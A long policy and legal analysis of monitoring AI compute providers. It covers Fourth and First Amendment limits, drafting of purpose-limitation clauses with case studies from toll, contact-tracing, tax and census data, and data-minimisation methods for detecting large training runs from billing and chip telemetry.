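The third-party doctrine comes from two Supreme Court decisions. In 1976 the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by the bank, because the customer had handed the information over voluntarily and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dialled on a landline. It distinguished those numbers, which the phone company recorded for its own business, from the content of the calls.

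Lower courts have since treated internet addresses and the "to" and "from" lines of emails like dialled numbers. Lu expects them to do the same with records of how much compute a customer bought and used. In the earlier language lab example, the Constitution would not protect the professor's name, the account that paid or the two million chip-hours, but it would probably protect the lab's code and training data.

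The Supreme Court's exceptions to the third-party doctrine have concerned individuals' private lives, such as visits to a doctor or a church. A company could object that chip-hours can reveal its plans, which a list of phone numbers rarely does, but a judge may have less sympathy for a company that wants to hide the size of its next model.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) was the first major exception. Police had obtained phone-company records showing which antennas a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search because they showed almost everywhere the suspect had been and because phone users do not really choose to share them. Phones create the records automatically, and modern life is difficult without a phone. The Court called its decision narrow. Some federal courts have been reluctant to extend it to other digital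 records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

Lu argues that handing data to a cloud company becomes less voluntary as cloud computing spreads. The argument is persuasive for email and increasingly for chatbots. It is less persuasive for large amounts of compute, such as 2,000 H100s, which hardly anyone needs to rent to take part in modern life.

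### What did *Chatrie* change?

After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police had no suspect. They obtained a warrant requiring Google to check its location records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users. Police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that obtaining the data was not a search, because it covered only two hours of movements and Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History service. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected that argument and concluded that it was a search.

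Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejected the idea that a request can be too small to count as a search. A regulator therefore could not avoid the Fourth Amendment by asking for only a brief extract from protected files. Kagan also compared location history to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's servers. Training data and models on a rented machine fit that description well.

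This comparison was not necessary to decide the case, so it does not bind lower courts. Crockford (2026), in *A surprisingly hopeful sign for privacy rights from the Supreme Court*, treats it as a sign of where the Court may be heading. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* goes further and argues that the third-party doctrine no longer applies to sensitive digital services such as messages, health logs and web browsing. The defence lawyers' association NACDL advises its members to apply a two-part test of how sensitive the data is and whether the user really meant to share it with the company.

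A compute bill has a weak claim to protection under both parts of the test, because it reveals little about anyone's private life and the customer expects the provider to read it. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, noted that the 1976 ruling on bank records still stands. He added that Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments also remain within the third-party doctrine, although they can be as revealing as a location record. That may be a fair criticism of the majority's logic, but lower courts have to follow the bank case until the Court overrules it.

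Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that a search had occurred but would have based that conclusion on property rights. Google's terms called location history the user's information, and users could edit, export or delete it, so Gorsuch considered it Chatrie's personal property. The same reasoning would favour cloud customers, because the big providers' terms leave customers in control of their content. It would not protect invoices, which customers have no right to rewrite. Gorsuch's approach and Kagan's would therefore protect roughly the same compute records.

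Prompts and answers are a harder case. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found no federal court decision on whether users can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. *Chatrie*, decided the next month, makes protection more likely. A saved conversation is at least as personal as a calendar, and the majority held that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The government can argue that a chatbot user is addressing the company's own system, much like someone typing a Google search. But people also rely on a company's system to deliver their email, so this seems a weak reason to treat chats differently from email.

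A right to a warrant may not narrow a search very much. Lawfare points out that *Chatrie* established only that the search had to be reasonable. The justices left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the warrant's later stages were invalid because officers could choose which users to investigate further without going back to a judge. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the request to nine only because Google insisted. The defendant may lose even if the warrant was invalid, since courts often admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith.

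In September 2025, federal authorities in a child-exploitation case obtained this kind of warrant for ChatGPT user data. They did not know the suspect's name, but the suspect had described two distinctive prompts to an undercover investigator. A similar warrant could ask a compute provider to name every customer who ran a certain kind of job in a certain month. If courts allow that, officials would still need a judge's approval to get the data, but one warrant could expose many innocent customers.

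Google's redesign did more to prevent this type of search than the ruling did. In July 2025, Google moved location history onto users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Compute providers whose customers hold their own encryption keys are in a similar position, unless the government can force them to build a way to access the data.

### When does monitoring compel speech?

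Customers would bring the Fourth Amendment claims, but providers could bring a First Amendment claim, arguing that a reporting duty forces them to speak. That claim would probably fail if the duty covered only ordinary business facts. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a Supreme Court decision on advertising, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the duty is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts also ask whether the duty is reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and national security would almost certainly count as one.

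A customer's name, payment details and internet address meet this standard, as do the time and size of a training run. Providers already have most of this information. A duty to report whether a model could help hackers is different because the provider would have to judge what the model is for, what it can do and which uses are malicious. None of these can be determined from the amount of compute. Lu argues that such a report would contain opinions as well as facts, so courts might apply a stricter test. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by asking for numbers and leaving the judgement to officials.

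A larger dispute is over forced decryption. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would bypass the security of an iPhone used by a gunman. Apple objected, partly on free-speech grounds. The FBI then got into the phone another way, so the court never ruled on Apple's objections.

Lu argues that ordering a provider to build a backdoor into its encryption would compel speech. Appeals courts, including the Sixth Circuit in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), have held that encryption code can express ideas. A provider's encryption also carries out its public promises about privacy, so Lu reasons that the order would make the provider act against those promises and in effect endorse the government's view of privacy. If so, the government would have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks the order would fail that test because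 a backdoor would expose every customer to catch a few, and those few could evade it by splitting up their training runs or adding their own encryption.

This is the weakest part of Lu's case. *Junger* concerned restrictions on an academic's encryption code, but a backdoor is a tool the provider would build for officials, and it need not be read as a statement. Courts distinguish expressive code from code that merely makes a machine work. The argument about promises is also weak, because a bank cannot avoid its reporting duties by advertising secrecy, and it is hard to see why a cloud company should be able to. The practical objections to a backdoor are much stronger, and customers could still argue that officials who used it were conducting an unlawful search.

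Lu recommends limiting reports to objective figures and transactional data, which would make a monitoring law fairly safe from constitutional challenge. But the Fourth Amendment protects these records least, so a law designed to survive in court could still let the government collect a great deal of data without a judge's approval. Restricting how officials can use the data might also help the law survive. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Supreme Court upheld a DNA-collection scheme partly because state law restricted how officials could use the records.

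### Which records would need a warrant?

These distinctions apply to customers in the United States. Foreign customers abroad may have no Fourth Amendment rights. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to apply the amendment to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico.

Officials would probably need a warrant for the following records, even if Congress passed no new law:

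- Training data, code and models that a customer keeps on rented machines. The claim is strongest when only the customer holds the encryption key.
- Saved prompts and answers, which closely resemble the emails and documents mentioned in *Chatrie*.
- Phone location history collected by an AI company's app, which *Chatrie* covers almost directly.

They would probably not need one for these, so a statute has to supply any limits on who sees the records and what officials do with them:

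- A customer's name, address, owners and payment details.
- Chip-hours, chip types and the volume of internet traffic.
- The date and size of a training run, and the name of the developer.
- Sales records and the locations of exported chips, which follow hardware and not a person.
- Basic login records, such as an internet address and a time.
- Anything that a provider's staff found for the company's own reasons and then handed over.

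Courts could go either way on the rest:

- Passports and face scans. They are highly sensitive, but users knowingly show them to the company so that it can check them.
- Months of login records from one person's phone. Courts have not protected single internet addresses, but a long series might show where someone lives, works and travels.
- Files or chats that software flagged and no employee opened, on which the appeals courts disagree.
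- The results of inspections that a law makes providers carry out. The provider would probably be a government agent, but the Supreme Court has allowed some warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries, and the government could argue that advanced computing has become one.

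## Can a law keep the data to one purpose?

The Constitution leaves names, bills and chip-hours largely unprotected, so rules about what officials may do with them have to come from a statute. The obvious choice is a purpose limitation, which bars officials from using data collected for one purpose for another, but none of the American compute bills includes one. Legislatures have put such limits on other data, including tax returns, census forms, road-toll records and the records of Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Some of these limits kept police from getting the data for years, while others failed the first time an agency asked for it. Much depends on the drafting, especially on how the clause deals with other laws.

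### Drafting a clause for a compute register

Suppose Congress creates the chip register that the Chip Security amendment would allow and extends it to large rentals, so that it includes the file on the language lab from the earlier example. A drafter in a hurry might write this:

> The Secretary may use information in the register to protect national security and for related purposes, and may share it with other agencies as appropriate, consistent with applicable law.

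A clause that allows the data to be used for "national security" and "related purposes" restricts almost nothing. "National security" covers catching smugglers, but officials could stretch it to include vetting foreign students or finding out who funds a campaign against data centres. Judges usually defer to the executive on what security requires. An immigration agency that wanted an AI lab's file would only have to argue that a student with an expired visa working there is a security matter. Under "related purposes", it would not have to argue even that.

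The words "consistent with applicable law" let other statutes override the clause, even though they sound like a safeguard. If another law lets an agency demand records with a subpoena, the agency can demand these records too.

A stronger clause might read:

> 1. An official may use register information only (a) to establish whether someone has illegally exported or diverted a chip that this Act covers, (b) to investigate or prosecute that offence, (c) to keep the register accurate and secure, or (d) to audit compliance with this section.
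> 2. This section applies despite any other law. No agency may obtain register information by subpoena, warrant or any other power, and no court may admit it as evidence, except for a use listed in paragraph 1.
> 3. These limits bind everyone who receives the information, and they cover copies, extracts and conclusions drawn from it.
> 4. They also cover records that a company keeps only because this Act requires it to.
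> 5. Before releasing a file, the registrar must confirm in writing that the request names the chip or transaction, the suspected offence and the official who will use the file.

Paragraph 1 is a closed list, so any use it omits is illegal, including visa enforcement. It lists uses rather than agencies because one agency can do several jobs. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for instance, both investigates smuggling and deports people. A clause that allowed sharing with ICE would let the lab's file pass from the smuggling team to the deportation officers. Paragraph 3 is meant to prevent such transfers.

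Paragraph 2 makes the clause override other laws. Without it, the closed list would bind a registrar deciding whether to share a file, but might not bind a prosecutor with a subpoena.

Paragraph 4 deals with duplicates, which US census law did not originally protect. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a company's own copies of its census forms, even though the law barred the commission from obtaining the originals. A year later, Congress made those copies immune from legal process. Paragraph 4 is narrower than that protection because it excludes records a provider would keep anyway. The immigration agency could still subpoena the lab's invoice, but not a list of students' nationalities that the provider had compiled only for the regulator.

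Even the strong clause has a drawback, because a detective investigating a murder could not search the register, however useful it might be. A legislature could add an exception for imminent threats to life, but other agencies would then ask for their own, and one broadly worded exception is enough to undo the restriction.

### The Privacy Act's "routine use" exception

The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids US federal agencies from disclosing a person's record without that person's written consent. The Act lists about a dozen exceptions, including one for "routine use" that effectively lets each agency create more of its own.

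A routine use is a disclosure of a record for a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". The agency describes the use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allows 30 days for comments. It doesn't need approval from Congress or a judge. Many agencies have published a routine use that applies when a record indicates that someone may have broken a law, and lets them refer the record to the body that enforces that law. If Commerce published one for a compute register, it could send the immigration agency any file that showed signs of a visa problem.

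The protection depends on how a court reads "compatible". In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), Navy investigators had sent a reservist's file to the immigration service, the reservist's civilian employer. The Third Circuit held that the purposes of collection and disclosure must genuinely converge, and that these did not. The D.C. Circuit read the word more loosely in a 1993 postal case, to mean little more than an absence of conflict. By that standard, catching visa offenders is probably compatible with catching smugglers.

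An agency can also avoid the question by using another exception, which allows disclosure for civil or criminal law enforcement if the head of the requesting agency asks in writing and specifies the record and the enforcement activity it is for. A visa case is civil law enforcement, so one letter could be enough to obtain the record.

The Act would protect few people in a compute register. It covers only US citizens and permanent residents, so it leaves out most foreign students and all companies and universities. It also applies only where an agency actually retrieves records by a person's name or other personal identifier. If officials searched the register by chip serial number or company name, the Act's limits on disclosure might not protect even the American professor who signed the lab's contract.

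### The 2025 order against "information silos"

In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directed agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records and data systems, and to help agencies share and combine those records. Agencies had 30 days to rescind or change guidance that hindered this access or sharing. They also had to review their regulations on data access, including the Privacy Act notices that list routine uses, and report which ones to drop or amend.

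The order's purpose is reasonable, because an agency that pays benefits can catch some fraud only by comparing its files with another agency's, and old rules can slow that down. Keeping data separate can also endanger security if one agency has a warning that another needs.

But the order makes sharing the default, even where an official wants to keep data to one use. Agencies must carry it out only as far as the law allows, so a statutory ban on other uses survives, but a promise in a manual or policy memo has no such protection. If BIS merely adopted a policy of using a chip register only against smuggling, that policy would be the kind of barrier the order directs agencies to remove. A purpose clause for compute therefore needs to be in the Act itself, because a limit left to the regulator's later guidance would have little chance of surviving.

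### Compatible use and national security in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts from a stricter position. Anyone who collects personal data must state a specific purpose and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with it. The regulation also explains how to judge compatibility:

- how closely the old and new purposes are linked
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, including its relationship with the person
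- how sensitive the data is
- what the new use could do to the person
- whether safeguards such as encryption are in place.

A European regulator that collected the students' names to check for smuggling would struggle to justify using them in a visa investigation on these grounds, because the link between the two purposes is weak and the consequences for a student could be severe. The GDPR does presume that use for research or statistics is compatible with the original purpose, if suitable safeguards exist.

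However, a national parliament can authorise an incompatible use by passing a law. The law must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the important interests listed in the GDPR, which include national security, defence and the prevention of crime. A separate directive sets similar rules for the police. The main advantages over the American Act are that a court can review whether the new use is proportionate, and an agency can't create the exception for itself with a notice.

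National security is a bigger gap, because the GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, such as a state's own security work. The Court of Justice narrowed that gap in *Privacy International* (2020), a case about British spy agencies. It held that EU law still applies when a government orders phone and internet companies to hand over customer data. By the same reasoning, an order to a compute provider would probably face EU review, while an intelligence agency's later use of the data might not. In any case, the GDPR protects people, so it would mostly not cover data on a company's chip-hours.

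### Truck tolls in Germany

Germany charges heavy lorries by distance on its motorways. Toll Collect, a private company until the federal government took it over in 2018, records where and when each lorry travels. The toll system is therefore a permanent register of commercial vehicles' locations, which detectives would want to search.

The original toll law limited the data to toll purposes but did not mention seizure. In 2003 a local court in Gummersbach allowed criminal investigators to obtain toll data under the general code of criminal procedure. Parliament responded the following year by adding a sentence to the law. As quoted in a research paper by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, the amended law allows officials to process and use the data only for the purposes of the toll law, and makes any transfer, use or seizure under other laws unlawful. Paragraphs 1 and 2 of the strong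 clause above contain the same combination. A regional court in Magdeburg applied the amended law in 2006 and refused investigators access to the data.

Political pressure to lift the purpose limit began early. The civil-liberties group Humanistische Union reported in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that an interior minister had told the German news agency dpa that the ministry was drafting a bill to do so. The group opposed the plan and pointed out that the Bundestag had approved the toll system only on condition that the limit was in place.

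The hardest test came between 2008 and 2013, when a lorry driver fired at other vehicles on German motorways hundreds of times. The toll data might have shown which lorries had been near each shooting, but the law barred the police from getting it. They set up their own number-plate cameras along the motorways, compared the plates with phone records and caught the driver. The head of the federal criminal police then asked for access to toll data in serious cases, and the interior minister raised the idea in coalition talks later that year. The proposal failed, and the newer toll law, from 2011, still contained the ban.

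Parliament has been more willing to change other rules on the data. A bill sent to the Bundesrat (2021), the chamber representing the German states, covered using toll data for statistics. Another (Bundesrat, 2025) created a legal basis for collecting data through an app on drivers' own phones. So even a well-drafted list can grow, though each addition needs a bill, which opponents can read and contest.

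### Contact tracing in Singapore and Australia

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The app, and later a small token for people who did not want to use a phone, recorded which other users had been nearby. From at least mid-2020, ministers gave what an opposition member called "blanket assurances" that the data would be used only for contact tracing (speech published by the Workers' Party, 2021).

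People had good reason to care about that promise, because the government was pressing them to join. It made further reopening depend on a sign-up rate of at least 70 percent. The opposition leader, Singh (2021), said in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that the rate rose from about 50 percent to that level in roughly two weeks in December 2020.

Two weeks later a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Tan (2021) answered in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code empowered them to obtain any data for criminal investigations. The next day the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that the police had already used the data once, in a murder investigation, as Malay Mail (2021) reported. Balakrishnan said that the earlier assurances were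 given without considering the code.

The promise failed without anyone breaking a law or hacking a database. It was only a statement by ministers, whereas the code was a statute, so the code prevailed. The government acknowledged its error in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement on the digital ministry's website, and promised to legislate. The February amendments, which MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) announced, limited criminal investigators' use of the data to seven categories of serious offence. This limit was real but looser than the original assurance, and most residents had signed up before they heard of it.

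Australia's federal government had already restricted by law the use of data from its COVIDSafe app, which also logged contacts between phones over Bluetooth. Within three weeks of the app's launch, Parliament passed the *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020*. The Act made it a crime to collect, use or disclose the app's data except for a few purposes. The main ones were contact tracing, keeping the system secure, supervision by the privacy commissioner, and investigating breaches of the Act itself. Police could therefore use the data to prosecute someone for misusing it, but not to investigate other crimes, such as murder. The Act also overrode any Australian law that was inconsistent with its prohibitions.

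The Act also covered accidental collection. If officers lawfully copied a suspect's phone and picked up COVIDSafe data along with everything else, they committed no crime as long as they deleted the app's data as soon as practicable after noticing it and did not otherwise look at it. They could still use the rest of the phone's contents as evidence. In November 2020 the inspector-general who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies reported that agencies had picked up some COVIDSafe data this way, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. A compute law would need a similar rule, since a search of a company's servers could easily turn up its filings to the register.

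The definition of protected data also excluded information that contact tracers obtained from other sources, such as patient interviews. That was practical, but it meant that the same fact could have strong protection in the app's database and much less in a tracer's notes. In its *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022*, the national privacy regulator (OAIC) found that state health authorities were complying with the Act's rules on handling data. It also identified risks, including that three of the authorities had copied app data into paper or electronic records.

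Western Australia also ran a state app, SafeWA, which recorded the venues people checked into. The state had told residents that their check-ins were for contact tracing only, but no statute held the police to this, so officers could lawfully obtain the records. The WA Government acknowledged in *New Bill to further protect information obtained for COVID-19 contact tracing* (2021) that they had done so in two investigations of serious crimes. When the government asked the police to stop, they refused, according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*.

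The government then rushed the *Protection of Information* Act (2021) through the Parliament of Western Australia. The Act confined the records to contact tracing and included a section on how it related to other state laws. The premier had asked the police to stop, without success, but parliament could stop them by changing the law. This is probably the clearest evidence in any of the cases that legal form matters, because the law changed while the app, the police force and the government stayed the same.

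COVIDSafe is weaker evidence than it first appears, because police may not have particularly wanted the records that the federal Act kept from them. The app barely worked, finding only two infected people whom human tracers had missed. Its data was also encrypted, and showed who had been near whom but not where. SafeWA held a searchable list of places and times, which is much more useful in a murder inquiry.

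### American tax records and immigration enforcement

Section 6103 of the US tax code is a detailed purpose limit that Congress wrote in 1976, after President Nixon's White House had tried to use tax records against people on its "enemies list". The section makes tax information confidential by default, then lists many exceptions.

Under the exception for ordinary crime, an agency needs a court order to obtain most of what taxpayers put in their returns. The agency's head can request other tax information in writing, without a court order. The request must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the criminal law at issue and the specific reason the information is relevant. Only officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information, and they may use it only for that case.

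Under this exception, disclosing a taxpayer's address does not require a court order, even though the address comes from the taxpayer. The section says that a taxpayer's identity, which it defines to include a mailing address, does not count as information from the taxpayer for this purpose. For years, though, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treated requests for addresses alone as invalid. It stated this in its manual and told the public that it had no authority to share tax data with ICE. Immigrants who filed taxes relied on such promises, the Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts said in a filing in one of the lawsuits that followed, *Community Economic Development Center of SEMA v. Bessent* (2026).

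In April 2025 the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, signed an agreement on sharing addresses. The statute's closed list of permitted purposes did not include deportation, which is a civil matter. But the list was still fairly open, because it included investigating any federal crime. Wilfully staying in the country after a final removal order can be a crime, so the agreement described the people whose addresses ICE wanted as subjects of criminal investigation.

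ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS supplied 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). It seems to have supplied so few more because ICE's file was hard to match to tax records than because of legal caution. For about 90 percent of those addresses, the IRS had matched a name and taxpayer number without comparing the address ICE supplied.

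The IRS checked the address box only for five or nine digits, the length of an American postal code, and accepted any digits, according to the court opinion quoted in Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* (2026). In February 2026 the IRS admitted that some of the boxes had contained entries such as "Unknown Address". It estimated that under 5 percent of the released records had this kind of problem, potentially affecting more than 2,000 people. A single ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses, although the statute requires each recipient to be working personally on the case.

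The courts have treated this as two questions. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to block the agreement itself. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, Judge Edwards (2026) wrote that the statute plainly allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a valid request. The narrower reading in the agency's manual did not bind the court, because a manual isn't law and judges must interpret the statute themselves. Immigrants had in effect been relying on agency policy, which gave them no more legal protection than the ministers' assurances did in Singapore.

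But the D.C. Circuit did enforce the statute's conditions. On 8 September 2026, a different panel upheld a November 2025 order that had stopped the IRS from using its procedure. Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that the panel objected most strongly to the missing addresses. It also criticised the automatic review of millions of records without anyone checking them individually. When the administration complained that the ruling hindered criminal investigations, Judge Cornelia Pillard replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

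The November order bound only the IRS, since ICE was not a party to that case, and by then ICE had the addresses. In February 2026, Judge Talwani, in a second court, temporarily barred ICE and its parent department from viewing, copying or relying on the information (*Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts et al v. Bessent*, 2026). The government appealed, arguing that the law authorised its policy and that the plaintiffs had no right to sue (Shaw, 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). At the most recent hearing, on 7 October 2026, the First Circuit's judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it target nearly anyone's private returns (Law360, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

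Section 6103 worked slowly and only partly. Its detailed conditions gave judges something definite to enforce, which a clause about "national security" would not have done. But the IRS both held the data and was the only check on each request, and it had sent tens of thousands of addresses before the first court order. Paragraph 5 of the strong clause is there for this reason. It would be stronger still if the registrar did not answer to the officials who wanted the sharing, although section 6103 shows that an agency can reduce even a written list of conditions to a search for five digits.

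### The US census in wartime

At the time of the 1940 US census, federal law restricted individual answers to statistical use, and President Franklin Roosevelt told the public that no one needed to fear that their personal affairs would be disclosed.

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau gave the military counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, down to city blocks in some places. The army used them to plan the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The confidentiality rule did little to prevent this because the counts were statistics. Totals from a compute register could do similar harm. A table of large rentals by city and customers' country of origin might let officials identify a single university lab, even if the table didn't name it.

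In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Secretary give census information to any federal agency for use in the war, even if another law forbade it. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that the Census Bureau had used this power to disclose names. In August 1943 it gave the Treasury Department a list of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, about a week after the Treasury asked.

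Congress let the wartime power lapse in 1947, and the modern census law is much stricter. It bans any non-statistical use of individual answers, and since 1962 it has also protected the copies of their answers that companies keep. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to let cities obtain the bureau's address lists, even to dispute its count of their residents.

None of that drafting would stop a later Congress from doing what Congress did in 1942, because a statute can override all existing laws but not future ones. The statute can only make the change visible, by requiring a public vote instead of just an agency notice or letter. That protection is modest in wartime, and the 1942 clause was one small part of a large emergency bill.

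### Features of the limits that held

The table compares the cases, with Australia's two apps on separate lines.

| Case | Promise | Legal form | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German truck tolls | Toll purposes only | Statute; closed list, and a ban on seizure since 2004 | Ministers and police, after violent crimes | Police remained shut out; parliament considered other uses |
| Singapore, TraceTogether | Contact tracing only | Ministers' assurances | A murder investigation | Police used the data; a later law limited them to serious crimes |
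| Australia, COVIDSafe | Contact tracing only | Statute; closed list that overrides other laws | Apparently little | No police use found |
| Western Australia, SafeWA | Contact tracing only | Government assurance | Two serious crimes | Police used the data until a statute stopped them |
| US tax records | No sharing with immigration authorities | Statute with a broad crime exception; the promise itself was agency policy | A deportation campaign | ICE received 47,289 addresses; courts then stepped in |
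| US census | Statistics only | Statute | War | Congress suspended the limit |

Promises not backed by a statute did worst. In Singapore and Western Australia, police used powers they already had, and in the tax case the IRS abandoned its own manual. The people who made these promises may not have lied, but they had no legal power to guarantee them.

A statute alone was not enough either. The German toll law had a purpose limit in 2003, but a court still let investigators obtain the data until parliament barred its seizure. The tax code had a closed list of permitted disclosures, but one item on it covered every federal crime. The two limits that best kept data from the police had both a narrow list and a clause that overrode other laws. Even these limits work only while the legislature supports them, as the census shows.

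Five cases cannot prove that the wording made the difference. They are known because a journalist, a judge or a member of parliament exposed them, so a case in which officials ignored a strong clause and nobody noticed would not be on the list. Strong clauses may also come from legislatures that would have resisted the police anyway. Germany's constitutional court recognised a right to control one's personal data in 1983, in a case about a census, so German ministers faced legal and political obstacles that an American official might not.

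The comparisons within a single case are more convincing because much less changed between the two periods. The police were the same before and after the SafeWA statute, and the German courts reached opposite results before and after the ban on seizure. Both comparisons support including a clause that deals expressly with other laws. Paragraph 5, the check on individual requests, is a reasonable lesson from the IRS's failure, but none of these cases tested it.

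The pressure on a compute register would probably be closer to the tax case than to COVIDSafe, because the register would be permanent, hold data that other agencies want, and single out foreign customers from the start. Among the successes, the German tolls are the closest match, since they also involve a lasting record of commercial equipment. The legal limit on using the toll data has held through pressure from ministers and a five-year manhunt, but it has not been tested in wartime.

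## How little data would be enough?

Where it is practical, data minimisation is a more reliable protection than a purpose limit. A later law can suspend any purpose limit, as Congress did with the census in 1942, but officials cannot misuse records that nobody collected. Spotting a very large training run requires little more than billing records. Checking that a chip is still outside China requires a few timed signals, and deciding whether somebody may use an AI model can require only a yes-or-no answer. Most current schemes collect much more than this.

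### Counting chip-hours

Suppose a law requires reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked American order. A chip like the H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, allowing for the time it spends waiting for data. A run at the threshold would therefore take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A company with 25,000 chips would need roughly 116 days to complete it.

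A compute provider can do this calculation from its billing records alone. The language lab in the earlier example used only about two million chip-hours, so its provider could rule it out without asking the lab any questions.

The answer depends on how fast the chips run. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or 130 million chip-hours. A cautious regulator would assume faster chips. At an H100's theoretical peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the run would take about 28 million chip-hours. A customer who used fewer than that could not have finished the run on that provider's H100s. The threshold would have to be lower for training in less precise arithmetic, which is faster.

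*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggested warning customers when they reach 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. On the first calculation, those warnings would come at about 35 million and 56 million chip-hours. A customer who reached the threshold would have to complete an identity check or lose access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to be near the threshold, since most use either far less compute or far more.

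The total also overstates the size of the largest run, because developers use some of the compute to test designs first. Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total compute is two to four times that of its final training run.

A bigger problem is that running a finished model also takes a lot of compute. A company that used 25,000 chips for 116 days to answer chatbot questions would get the same bill as one that used them to train a model. Chip-hours therefore only set an upper limit on how much training a customer could have done. They are enough to rule out a large training run by a small customer, but not to prove that a large customer trained anything.

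### Telling training from everyday use

To settle that question, a provider needs more evidence about the work. Heim and colleagues sorted the available records into five groups, based partly on interviews with providers.

| Record | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | What it helps to check | Can a customer fake or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, login times | Yes | Identity | Much of it |
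| Billing details | Type of hardware, hours used | Yes | Type and size of job | Hardly or not at all |
| Readings from the whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Type and size of job | Yes, but the job would probably run slower |
| Readings from each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Type and size of job | Yes, but the job would probably run slower |
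| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Type and size of job, and details such as the training data | Providers usually cannot see it |

Billing details are among the least personal records in the table and the hardest to fake, while customer information is the most personal and fairly easy to fake. A regulator looking for large training runs should therefore check billing details first and ask for names only when those details give it a reason to.

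The customer's order may also help distinguish training from everyday use. Egan and Heim point out that it specifies the type of cluster and how the chips are connected, both of which tend to differ between the two. They also suggested looking at patterns of network traffic, but acknowledged in 2023 that it was not always clear what a customer was using compute for.

Researchers have since become much better at detecting training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings contained no code or data. Their software used them to identify training with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine models of chip, though it did worse on disguised jobs.

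Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified what a chip was doing from its power use alone. They put a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their method distinguished training, everyday use and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models not used to develop it. The regular updates to a model's parameters made training especially easy to recognise. A real training run uses thousands of chips, so the method still needs testing on a full cluster.

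These error rates are low for research but rather high for law enforcement. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly flagged about 3 percent of non-training work as training, so a provider that checked 1,000 large non-training jobs would falsely accuse about 30 customers. Heim and colleagues had warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error led to a report to a regulator. They proposed asking customers to declare what each job was, checking the declaration with software, and following up only if the software's result contradicted the declaration or was inconclusive. Most of the 30 customers would then get a question from their provider instead of being reported to the regulator.

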